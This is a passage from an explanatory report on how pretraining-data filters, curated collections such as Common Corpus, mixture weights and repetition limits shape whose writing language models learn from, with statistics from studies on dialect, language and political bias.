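The scores had little to do with quality in the ordinary sense. Articles from news outlets with high and low ratings for factual accuracy had the same distribution of scores. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the examiners' marks were barely related to the scores, while the essay question changed the scores by up to 67 points. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored below fan fiction.

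*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied the writers more directly, using what they say about themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and country where possible, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. For most filters, they simulated one policy that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages and another that removes only the bottom 10%. If a filter treated all groups alike, the first policy would keep 10% of each group's pages and the second would remove 10%.

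With the GPT-3 mix of training examples, the strict policy kept 37% of game developers' pages, and the mild one removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit favoured software and news, while one trained on Wikipedia favoured universities, film and music. Pages from less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. In a regression, a site's topic generally affected quality scores more than its continent or whether its owner was a person or an organisation.

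A common set of rules on length, symbols and repetition removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had predicted that organisations' polished pages would do better. They also unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

Language identifiers had the clearest geographical effect. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained many foreign names. A language identifier may therefore remove a Korean shop's page from an English corpus because the page has a Korean translation below the English text.

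### The classifiers in use now

Two newer designs have partly replaced the Wikipedia-and-books filter. For the educational classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a large language model graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model was trained to predict those grades so that it could score the whole crawl with less compute. The instruction-style classifier behind DCLM, another open corpus, uses instructions with answers and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations as its positive examples. Some developers combine the two approaches. The positive examples for *MiniCPM4* (2025) include highly graded pages, instruction data and textbook-style text written by a language model.

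Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text. Their scores may differ because the dialect classifier labels pages full of musicians' names as African American English. Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-based filter favours sites about music.

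FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share of the dialect of any corpus in the study, at 0.0009% of documents, compared with 0.03% in the unfiltered FineWeb. By this measure, educational filtering cut the dialect's share to about a thirtieth. Much of the removed text was probably song lyrics and keyword lists, which few people would call educational. But hardly anyone writes textbooks in a vernacular dialect, so a filter for textbook-like prose will remove almost all of it, even without a rule about dialect.

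The educational classifiers also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average grade from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three such classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. These figures are approximate because the rewriting may have changed some content too. Human graders applying the same criteria to 100 pages gave grades 0.77 points lower than the language model's, but the researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so that gap may not hold for ordinary pages.

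This preference may spread to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends English classifiers to about a hundred languages. Few tests exist for the less common ones, so the paper checks whether the classifiers score synthetic encyclopedia-like text above web samples. A classifier that only rewarded encyclopedic style would also pass this test.

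Filters also affect which people the remaining text describes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) identified about 128,000 mentions of known people in each of five Common Crawl samples and counted how many each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to mean people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in the West.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
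|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist, sentence by sentence | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia examples | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, Reddit-linked examples | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The filters for harmful text removed mentions of women more often, partly because they removed many mentions of pornographic actresses, while the quality filters removed mentions of men more often. A developer who checked only one type of filter would misjudge the effect of the whole pipeline.

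### Measuring the losses

Anyone who controls a pipeline can run the same kind of check:

1. **Keep the discarded text**, with a record of which filter removed each document. Without it, nobody can calculate a removal rate.
2. **Label a sample by group.** The label can come from dialect, location, an author's own description or the people a text mentions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), for example, matches words for nationality and gender against a public database. Members of the group should check some of the labels, since Deas and colleagues found so many errors that way.
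3. **Compute each group's removal rate**, in documents and in tokens.
4. **Read what was lost.** If one group lost spam and another lost essays, equal removal rates would hide the difference. Lucy and colleagues read 20 pages from each heavily filtered topic and found mostly product listings, whose original pages had probably relied on pictures.

Small groups need to be sampled separately, because a random sample of the corpus contains few of their documents. Only about 0.11% of C4's documents before the blocklist were labeled as African American English, so a random sample of 100,000 would include roughly 110 of them. With that many, a removal rate of 42% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Sampling 1,000 documents from the group reduces the margin to about 3 points.

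Relative survival then compares two groups:

relative survival = share of one group's documents that survive ÷ share of the other's that survive

In C4, 58% of documents in African American English survived the blocklist, compared with 93.8% of those in White-aligned English, which gives a relative survival of 0.58 ÷ 0.938 = 0.62. For Hispanic-aligned English it is 0.72. When a filter removes few documents, one group's removal rate can be several times another's even though their survival rates are almost equal. Stranisci and Hardmeier's toxicity classifier removed Western women three times as often as Western men, but the relative survival was 0.99.

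When filters follow one another, their relative survivals multiply. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 documents in each dialect, applies the C4 blocklist, and then applies a quality filter that keeps 10% of the remaining White-aligned documents and 7% of the remaining African American English ones. (The second pair of rates is invented.)

| | White-aligned | African American English | Relative survival |
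|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| After the blocklist | 9,380 | 5,800 | 0.62 |
| After the quality filter | 938 | 406 | 0.43 |

A second filter that treated both dialects equally would still leave the figure at 0.62, because filters only remove text. The second filter's rates must be measured on documents that survived the first. If both filters would remove the same pages, the second has less left to remove, and multiplying rates from separate tests exaggerates the loss. Lucy and colleagues tested their filters separately and warn that developers combine them in practice.

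The losses are worse when the group was scarce to begin with. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a filter for captioned pictures and found that it removed some already underrepresented groups at higher rates than others. They call this exclusion amplification. A group that starts with a representation ratio of 0.5 and survives filtering at 0.62 times the average rate ends up with a ratio of 0.31.

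### The case for filtering, and gentler methods

Developers filter text because it produces better models. *Organize the Web* (2025) compares models of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on equal amounts of text. The average score on nine tests was 51.6 without a quality filter, 54.2 with the educational filter and 55.1 with the instruction-style filter. Training cost depends on the number of tokens, so filtering gives a better score for the same training cost. An unfiltered crawl is also full of spam and pornography that hardly anyone wants a model to imitate.

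The tests favor some kinds of text over others, though. The educational filter raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 30.3 to 34.3, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which asks how everyday scenes continue, from 57.5 to 56.0. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports a similar split between the educational and instruction-style corpora, and its developers chose a mix of 60% educational and 40% instruction-style text. None of these tests would detect the loss of a dialect, so a developer who checks only the average score would have no reason to restore it.

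Good evidence also supports removing dangerous material. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which removing text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut harmful capabilities by 33% without hurting general performance. But a quality filter is a poor substitute for a safety filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier's classifier with Reddit-linked examples kept 69.3% of toxic sentences but only 55% of all sentences. The *Apertus* team (2025), which built an open multilingual model, skipped the toxicity filter on its educational subsets because it considered them already filtered. That assumption may hold for educational classifiers, but Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test them, so it needs checking.

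Developers can lose less text by removing single sentences or lines and keeping the rest of the page. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a language model labelled bad lines, and a small model trained on the cleaned text did as well as one trained on the uncleaned text, or slightly better, with less data. The labelling model sometimes marked "shut up" as toxic, so its judgements need auditing too. Developers can also rebalance topics and formats after filtering. In *Organize the Web* this raised the average test scores to 56.2 and 56.1, so correcting a filter's skew need not reduce performance. However, the new balance was fitted to two of the tests and was not chosen to represent writers.

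Dodge and colleagues advise against word blocklists altogether. Hateful text often contains none of the listed words, and a slur that a group has reclaimed means something different when its members use it. Given how much harmless text C4 lost, their advice seems right, at least for lists that remove whole documents.

### Filtering by values, and doing it again

A developer can also ask a language model to judge each document against an AI constitution. Young proposes doing this in rounds. In each round, the developer trains a model on the corpus, has it score every document for conflict with the constitution, and removes those that score above a threshold. The next round starts with a new model trained on the remaining text. Young hopes that a model trained on cleaner text will notice subtler problems, but the paper contains no experiment.

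The process must eventually stop because each round can only remove documents from a finite corpus. At that point, the latest model would filter out nothing from its own training text. This guarantee is weak, as Young partly acknowledges, because a flawed constitution produces a corpus with the same flaws, and even an empty corpus would meet the definition.

Young also calculates how fast repeated filtering would remove harmful text. If each round removes a fraction p of what remains, a fraction (1 − p)ⁿ is left after n rounds. Removing 80% and then half of the rest leaves 10%. But the calculation assumes that each new model catches something its predecessor missed. If a new model classifies text the same way as its predecessor, its round removes nothing.

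The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. Suppose each round of filtering wrongly removes 2% of one group's harmless documents and 10% of another's. The second group's survival rate is 0.92 times the first's after one round and 0.65 times after five. Young gives a bound on how much useful text the process can lose, but the proof covers only useful documents that are also harmful. It leaves out harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake, like the discussions of same-sex marriage missing from C4.

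Young suggests the gentler option of changing how often each document appears in training instead of deleting it. The model compares documents in pairs, and the developer multiplies each one's sampling weight by the share of comparisons it wins. This keeps useful but risky material available, though several rounds can still come close to deletion. If win rates stay the same, a document that wins 40% of its comparisons falls to 13% of the weight of one that wins 60% after five rounds.

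It is unclear whether a model trained without harmful text can recognise it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work in which removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity. Young replies that such text would stand out to a model that had seen only clean writing. That may be true of crude abuse, but a filter that relies on unfamiliarity would also tend to flag harmless dialects and subjects that earlier rounds of filtering had made rare.

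Young argues that people could oversee the process by reading a sample of the final corpus, which is much easier than interpreting the inside of a model. Such a sample would reveal harmful documents that got through. Auditors would also have to sample the discarded text after every round to find harmless documents that the filters removed.

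## Choosing curated collections and setting their weights

Filters can only remove text, so a developer who wants more writing from a missing group has to find it elsewhere, usually in a curated collection. A curated collection is a set of texts chosen by source, such as an encyclopedia, a library's scanned books or a court's opinions. These collections are cleaner and better documented than a web crawl, but they have their own biases, which depend on who wrote for the institution and what it kept. The developer must also decide how much of the training run each collection gets. For a small collection, that share determines how many times the model trains on the same pages.

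### Whom each kind of collection represents

Most developers use Wikipedia, and men write most of it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in which women and girls made up only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors. The size of a Wikipedia edition is also a poor guide to how many people write in the language. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a large open dataset of the same name with 6.1 million documents in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, almost as many as in Spanish. But the Cebuano documents average 176 tokens, compared with about 7,100 for the Spanish ones. Most of the Cebuano documents are probably encyclopedia stubs, because a computer program wrote millions of short articles for the Cebuano Wikipedia.

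The bias of a book collection depends on where the books came from. BookCorpus, which OpenAI used to train its first GPT model, consists of about 11,000 self-published books. Bandy and Vincent (2021) found in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* that about a quarter of them are romance novels. Library scans are skewed differently. For example, Common Corpus contains 27.2 billion tokens of Latin books but only 0.3 billion of Arabic ones.

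Free news collections are mostly old, because today's newspapers are under copyright and a third of news outlets barred OpenAI's crawler in 2025. The American newspapers in Common Corpus date from 1690 to 1963. They supply 199.3 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as the Spanish-language newspapers.

Nearly 85% of the scientific documents in Common Corpus are in English, even though academic papers come from all over the world. The US Patent and Trademark Office alone supplies 49% of the corpus's government and legal portion, all of it from 2019 to 2022.

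Forums have the most informal writing of these sources, but the users of some forums skew young and male. In a 2016 survey that Bender and colleagues cite, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The balance may have changed since then.

Combining collections doesn't necessarily cancel their biases. Patents, American court opinions and most scientific papers are in English, so a developer who adds them to an English-heavy crawl may make the imbalance worse.

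### Common Corpus

Common Corpus, a project led by the French company Pleias, contains only text that anyone may use for any purpose because it is out of copyright or under an open licence. It has just under two trillion tokens in 517 million documents.

| Part | Main contents | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Old books and newspapers | 886 | 44.3% |
| Open Government | Patents, laws, court cases, company filings | 407 | 20.4% |
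| Open Code | Computer programs | 283 | 14.2% |
| Open Science | Papers and theses | 281 | 14.1% |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts | 73 | 3.7% |
| Open Semantic | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as text | 68 | 3.4% |

Little of this text is in ordinary web corpora. Langlais and colleagues checked the top thousand domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. The text can differ even when the sources are the same, because a crawler often saves only the web page with a paper's abstract, while the Common Corpus team collected the full PDF.

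Other open collections are less varied in language. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) released eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, but only in English. Common Corpus has at least ten billion tokens in each of nine languages, all of them European, including Latin.

The table below compares its representation ratios with those of Common Crawl, using the same speaker figures as before.

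| Language | Share of Common Corpus | World's speakers | Ratio to speakers | Common Crawl's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.5% | 18.5% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| French | 13.8% | 3.8% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| German | 5.6% | 1.6% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 2.3% | 6.8% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Russian | 0.47% | 3.1% | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Japanese | 0.14% | 1.5% | 0.09 | 3.7 |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 4.1% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Chinese | 0.11% | 14.3% | 0.008 | 0.39 |

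For every language here except German, the curated corpus matches the world's speakers less closely than the raw crawl does. The comparison is rough, because one set of ratios uses tokens and the other uses pages, and code makes up 14% of Common Corpus. But neither problem is large enough to explain a fiftyfold difference for Chinese. A more likely reason is that the team took its books and newspapers only from institutions in the United States and the European Union.

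Scanned text also needs repair, because the software that turns page images into text makes many mistakes on old print. The team trained a language model to correct these errors. It usually stays close to the original but can rewrite badly damaged pages, so some of the "historical" prose is partly the work of a modern model. The team also filtered the old books and newspapers for toxic passages, because many contain the prejudices of their time.

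Pleias trained two small models on the corpus. The table compares the larger one, which has 1.2 billion parameters, to two models of about the same size, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Multilingual test | Pleias 1.2B | Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the grammatical sentence | 79.7% | 79.9% | 69.9% |
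| Picking the right end to a story | 52.6% | 59.4% | 51.7% |
| Picking a likely cause or effect | 54.1% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

The Pleias model is as good as Gemma at grammar but only slightly better than guessing at everyday events. These results can't show whether training on patents and old newspapers caused that weakness, because the three models differ in more than their corpora. OLMo is also at a disadvantage on multilingual tests because its training text was mostly English. The grammar scores do suggest that a small model can learn many languages reasonably well from openly licensed text. Large models need more text than this, and the recent ones that Langlais and colleagues list used 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

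### How licences tilt a corpus

Using text with clear permission lets developers avoid lawsuits and publish the corpus so that others can audit it. Permission is also getting harder to assume on the web. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restrict crawling of 45% of C4.

But copyright law then decides much of what the model reads. Where a library had not already established that a work was free to use, the Common Corpus team applied three rules:

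- **Authors from outside the United States:** the author must have been dead for 70 years.
- **American authors:** 95 years must have passed since publication.
- **Unknown or collective authors, as with most newspapers:** the work must date from before 1884. This allows 70 years for the author to live after publication and another 70 after death.

Under the first rule, the novels of a French writer who died in 1990 stay out of the corpus until 2061, however many people read them. The corpus includes recent text only if its owner has given permission or the law leaves it free, which mostly means official documents, open-access research, free software and Wikipedia. Most of the fiction and journalism of the past eighty years is missing, so a model trained on such a corpus learns about the nineteenth century from novels and newspapers, but about the twenty-first mainly from patents, regulations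 and research papers.

Official documents also favour languages with government support. The EU publishes its laws in 24 languages, including Maltese, which is probably why Maltese has 3.6 billion tokens in Common Corpus despite having only about half a million speakers. Hindi has several hundred million speakers but 0.46 billion tokens, or about one token per speaker, compared with roughly 7,000 for Maltese. Latin, which has no native speakers, has 36 billion tokens.

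A corpus chosen by licence is therefore useful as a supplement, but I would not treat "open" as a synonym for "representative".

### Collecting missing text on purpose

Some languages have little text on the web or in Western libraries, so people have to write or record new material. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation brought together 60 organisations to do this on a larger scale. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as governments and groups that already work on particular languages, such as Masakhane in Africa and AI4Bharat in India. They aim to ensure that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages can use AI in their own language and voice (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The members plan to build shared datasets, tests of progress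 and working tools, and to settle the coalition's governance over the coming year.

Much of the new material will be speech. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) describes Project Vaani, a Google-funded effort to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. At 150 spoken words a minute, a full transcript would contain about 1.35 billion words, compared with 128 million words of Hindi in Common Corpus. The recordings cover many languages and dialects, so each gets only part of the total, but the comparison gives an idea of how much a deliberate effort can add.

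Even the developers acknowledge the need. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Mistakes can be serious in medicine. The foundation gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken, which a model could translate as saying she has thrown away water.

People disagree more about who should control the data. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the dataset-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, says the "original sin" of AI was that developers scraped so much text from the internet. She objects partly because of consent and partly because of bias, since she does not think a model trained mostly on sites like Reddit could represent many cultures. Her platform lets communities share their recordings and writing on their own terms.

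The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, which the coalition's members signed, calls for open licences that let every developer use the data, and also for consent, data sovereignty (a community's authority over its own data) and local ownership. These aims can conflict. Under a fully open licence, anyone may use the data for any purpose without asking, so a community that publishes its stories this way can't later refuse a company it distrusts or charge it a fee. But if every developer had to negotiate access, large companies could afford to do so more easily than a local university. The text calls for openness only for "non-proprietary" data, which may let communities keep some material under their own terms. The members haven't yet decided how that would work.

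The text also sets no target for any particular language, so the members could make most of their progress in a few large ones. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), a member, warns that the scale of the effort will matter only if members follow through. It asks developers to test their systems on languages with little data.

### Mixture weights

Once the developer has the text, its share of the training run is still open. This share is called the mixture weight. If each language got a weight in proportion to its text, small languages would almost disappear, so developers often use a formula that boosts them:

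p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

Here n_i is the number of tokens available in language i, p_i is its share of the run, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The shares are proportional to the available text at α = 1 and equal for all languages at α = 0. Some papers instead use a "temperature" τ = 1/α.

Suppose a developer has 900 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, and has the budget to train on 901 billion. With α = 0.7, English gets a weight of 900^0.7, or about 117, and Swahili gets a weight of 1. Swahili's share is 1 ÷ 118, or 0.85%, which is 7.6 billion tokens. Since the developer has only 1 billion, the model trains on each Swahili text about eight times.

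| α | Swahili's share of the run | Times the model reads each Swahili text | Share of the English text it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.85% | 8 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 29 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 104 | 89% |
| 0 | 50% | 451 | 50% |

Developers choose very different values. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3, following two earlier multilingual models. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of languages used in Southeast Asia, uses about 0.83. It reports that the adjustment reduced English from 94.3% to 89.7% of its training text, and that it aimed to match the share of English in Meta's Llama 2.

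The formula does not include the number of speakers, so two languages with a billion tokens each get the same weight even if one has a hundred times as many speakers. A developer whose reference population is the world's speakers could replace n_i with the number of speakers of each language.

### How often a model can reread the same text

A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it, and its predictions on new text get worse. Earlier research on corpora in which all the text repeats found that training on the same text about four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, and many developers adopted four as a limit.

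Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found that this limit is too strict when only part of the mix repeats. In more than 2,000 training runs, they combined a scarce source, such as German, French, Swahili or mathematical web pages, with a practically unlimited supply of fresh English. Results on the scarce source were best with as many as 15 to 20 passes through it, apparently because the fresh text keeps the model from overfitting the repeated part.

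Their results also suggest choosing the number of readings first and the weight second:

number of readings = weight × length of the run ÷ size of the source

With 50 million tokens of German, the best weight was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one of 539 million. Both weights amount to about 20 passes over the German, because the larger model trained on about five times as much text.

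In the Swahili example, 15 to 20 readings would mean a weight of 1.7% to 2.2%, or an α of about 0.56 to 0.60. The older limit of four readings gives an α of about 0.8. At α = 0.3, the model reads the Swahili text more than 100 times, compared with 20 at the upper end of the new range. I would be careful with the exact numbers, because the largest model in the study had 805 million parameters, and the best number of readings fell with larger models and rose with longer training.

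Sedova and colleagues describe the falling value of each reading with this formula:

value in fresh tokens = size of the source × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

where r is the number of readings and r₁ is a constant that they estimate from experiments. Take an invented value of 10 for r₁ and a source of one billion tokens. Five readings are then worth 4.3 billion fresh tokens, 20 are worth 9.5 billion and 100 are worth 11 billion. The last 80 readings use up 80 billion tokens of the run and add the value of only 1.5 billion.

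A looser quality filter can be better than more repetition. In one set of runs on English text, a model trained on the next 9% of documents by quality score was, by the end, better at predicting high-quality text than a model trained on the top 1%, with an average loss of 2.33 compared with 2.80. If this holds for other languages, a strict filter is a particularly bad idea for a language with little text.

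### What the other languages lose

In a run of fixed length, each extra token of Swahili replaces a token of English. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) gives an example from the development of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the developers boosted the small languages by lowering α from about 0.7 to 0.3, perplexity in the language with the least text improved from 3.55 to 3.22. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It got worse in all four of the languages with the most text, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared most about those four and decided not to boost the small languages.

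Adding languages may also do harm even when no text is cut, because the languages compete for capacity in the same model. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality and disagree about how serious it is. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found little sign of it in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the average loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 languages. When they gave the smaller languages a larger share, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707.

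Dag and colleagues did find that smaller models performed worse when trained on more languages. They compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on those 12 and 188 others, keeping the amount of text in each of the 12 the same. On the original 12, the average penalty with 200 languages was 0.080 higher in ordinary models, but only 0.014 higher in models with 32 "experts", which are separate sub-networks. Only one expert handles each token, so the model can store more without much extra computation per token.

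The two results are compatible if the curse comes mainly from limited model capacity. *ATLAS* (2025), which tested models of up to eight billion parameters, supports that reading, because enlarging the model reduced the losses from adding languages more than training it on more text did. Poor text may be another cause. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, DatologyAI (2026) studied 13 languages and attributed many of the reported losses to fixable problems with data quality. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Foroutan's team also names noisy text in small languages as part of the problem.

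An average across languages can hide losses in individual ones. Dag and colleagues estimate that increasing the number of languages from 50 to 200 requires 1.92 times as much computation to return the original 50 to their previous average performance. Even then, 32 of the 50 still performed worse than before. With 2.32 times the original computation, one setup left none of them worse off.

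## Testing whether the corpus's bias reaches the model

A bias in the training text matters most if the model picks it up, and researchers look for evidence of this in three ways. The simplest is to find a bias in a corpus and check whether a model trained on it has the same bias. A single match can be a coincidence, so some researchers compare the corpus and the model on several topics and calculate the correlation. A correlation can still have other causes, so the best evidence comes from changing the text, training a model on it and checking whether the model's answers change. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so these experiments usually train an existing model further on added text.

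### A match in C4

Dodge and colleagues looked for a matching bias in UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of T5, which Google had pretrained on C4. They gave it 294,000 multiple-choice questions, each comparing people from two of 15 ethnic groups. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman are taking classes together, and the model has to pick which of them was a bad driver. Nothing in the question gives the answer, so an unbiased model would associate each group with the positive quality about half the time. UnifiedQA did so 67.1% of the time for "Jewish", 60.6% for "Asian", 39.3% for "Black" and 37.0% for "Arab".

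The researchers then found every paragraph in C4 containing the word "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the positive and negative words in it, using a list of words scored for sentiment. Positive words made up 73.2% of the 3.4 million counted near "Jewish", compared with 65.7% of the 1.2 million near "Arab". The corpus is therefore biased toward the same group as the model.

This is weak evidence. The gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 2.0 and 1.4 points with two other word lists. The test also covers only one pair of groups, and an unrelated corpus and model would put two groups in the same order half the time. The researchers chose this pair because the model's scores for the two groups were far apart and the words were easy to search for. UnifiedQA's later training on questions and answers may also have contributed to its preference.

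Counting words near a group's name is also a crude way to measure how a text treats the group. In C4's articles from Al Jazeera, only 42.5% of the sentiment words near "Jewish" and 42.8% of those near "Arab" were positive, probably because many of the articles were about war. A report that sympathises with the victims of a bombing still contains many negative words. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a causal link between C4 and the model's bias.

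### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares political views in training text with those of the resulting models. The researchers used Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose pretraining corpora do not overlap. They also had the midtraining and post-training data for Olmo 3.

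The researchers drew 500,000 documents from Olmo's pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the others, giving every document the same chance of selection. They excluded code, mathematics and text that was not in English. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the researchers used the left or right label. If one label was left and the other right, they used Gemma's.

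In every dataset, the classifier labelled more documents left than right. It also missed more of the left-leaning ones. On a set of American news articles that people had already labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents from Olmo's corpus it did better, finding 81% and 89%. These percentages are the classifier's recall, and a simple correction divides each count by its recall:

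corrected ratio = (left count ÷ left recall) ÷ (right count ÷ right recall)

| Training text | Left | Right | Ratio | Corrected with news recall | Corrected with corpus recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 2.25 | 1.94 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 2.11 | 1.82 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 2.89 | 2.49 |
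| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 3.24 | 2.80 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 7.98 | 6.90 |
| Olmo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 5.67 | 4.90 |

The correction raises every ratio, by 27% with the news figures and by 10% with the corpus figures. But it doesn't account for neutral documents that the classifier mislabelled as left or right, and these could matter a lot because about 94% of the sample from Olmo's corpus is neutral. If the classifier had mislabelled just 1% of the neutral documents as left, the true ratio would be about 1.3 instead of 1.77, before any correction for recall. If the same number of errors had been split evenly between left and right, the true ratio would be about 2.0. The test on documents from Olmo's corpus contained no neutral documents, so it can't show how often the classifier mislabels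 them or in which direction.

Ceron and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.73 to 1.82 for the first ratio, but this covers only sampling error. Classifier errors add much more uncertainty. They would have to be fairly lopsided to reverse the direction, though, so left-leaning documents probably do outnumber right-leaning ones.

### Whether the imbalance is a bias

A ratio above 1 is a bias only relative to a reference population. If three fifths of the people who write about politics in English leaned left, a corpus that represented them faithfully would have a ratio of 1.5. A developer who wanted to represent voters would need a different ratio for each country, and perhaps for each election.

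In a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 of the most visited American news outlets, which they had sorted into left and right by the human labels on their articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 79.9% to 85.9% of the matched documents, depending on the corpus. But 74 of the 94 outlets (78.7%) were left-leaning. Left-leaning outlets therefore have a representation ratio of 1.02 to 1.09 relative to that list, so the corpora are only slightly to the left of the outlets they draw on.

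The meaning of "left" also depends on the country. The classifier's instructions define left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative, and list support for social programs as a sign of the left. A British page defending public healthcare could therefore count as left-leaning, although many British conservatives would agree with it.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents aren't always about the same subjects either. Subjects such as the federal government and climate were common on both sides, but minority rights and affordable housing appeared mostly in left-leaning documents, and taxation, gun laws and Christianity mostly in right-leaning ones. A single ratio of left to right hides these differences. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4 and found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights but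 a fairly even balance on economic topics.

A developer could bring the ratio to 1 by removing left-leaning documents or repeating right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues recommend documenting the political content instead. They argue that complete neutrality is impossible, since giving every opinion equal space would include defenses of Nazism. Balance can also conflict with accuracy. A page calling for cuts to carbon emissions counts as left-leaning, and a developer who balanced it with a page opposing the cuts would still need to check that the science in both was correct.

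### How much a correlation of 0.88 shows

For the comparison with the models, Ceron and colleagues measured views on eight policy issues. A language model judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and the researchers calculated a stance between −1 and 1:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

They tested the trained models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement came in six wordings and with twelve sets of instructions, and the model answered each version 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. The researchers averaged the answers on each issue and correlated the results with the stances in the training text. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs, ranging from 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, to 0.96 for Olmo after it had learned from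 example answers.

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue, even though there were thousands of answers. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3). With r = 0.88 and n = 8, z is 1.38 and the standard error is 0.45. Converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be moderate or almost perfect. Averaging seven pairs adds little certainty, because they share the same eight issues and five of them involve Olmo 3.

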